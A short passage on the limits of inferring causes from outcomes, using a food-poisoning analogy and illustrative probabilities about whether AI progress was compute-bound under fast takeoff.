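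The outcomes also can't prove what limited progress. When both actors are ill, there is still a 12% chance that the food was fine. In the AI example, if takeoff is fast, the chance that the world was compute-bound is 7% when the lead is volatile and 40% when it is stable. The claim also doesn't cover when human-level AI will arrive or which company will be ahead.
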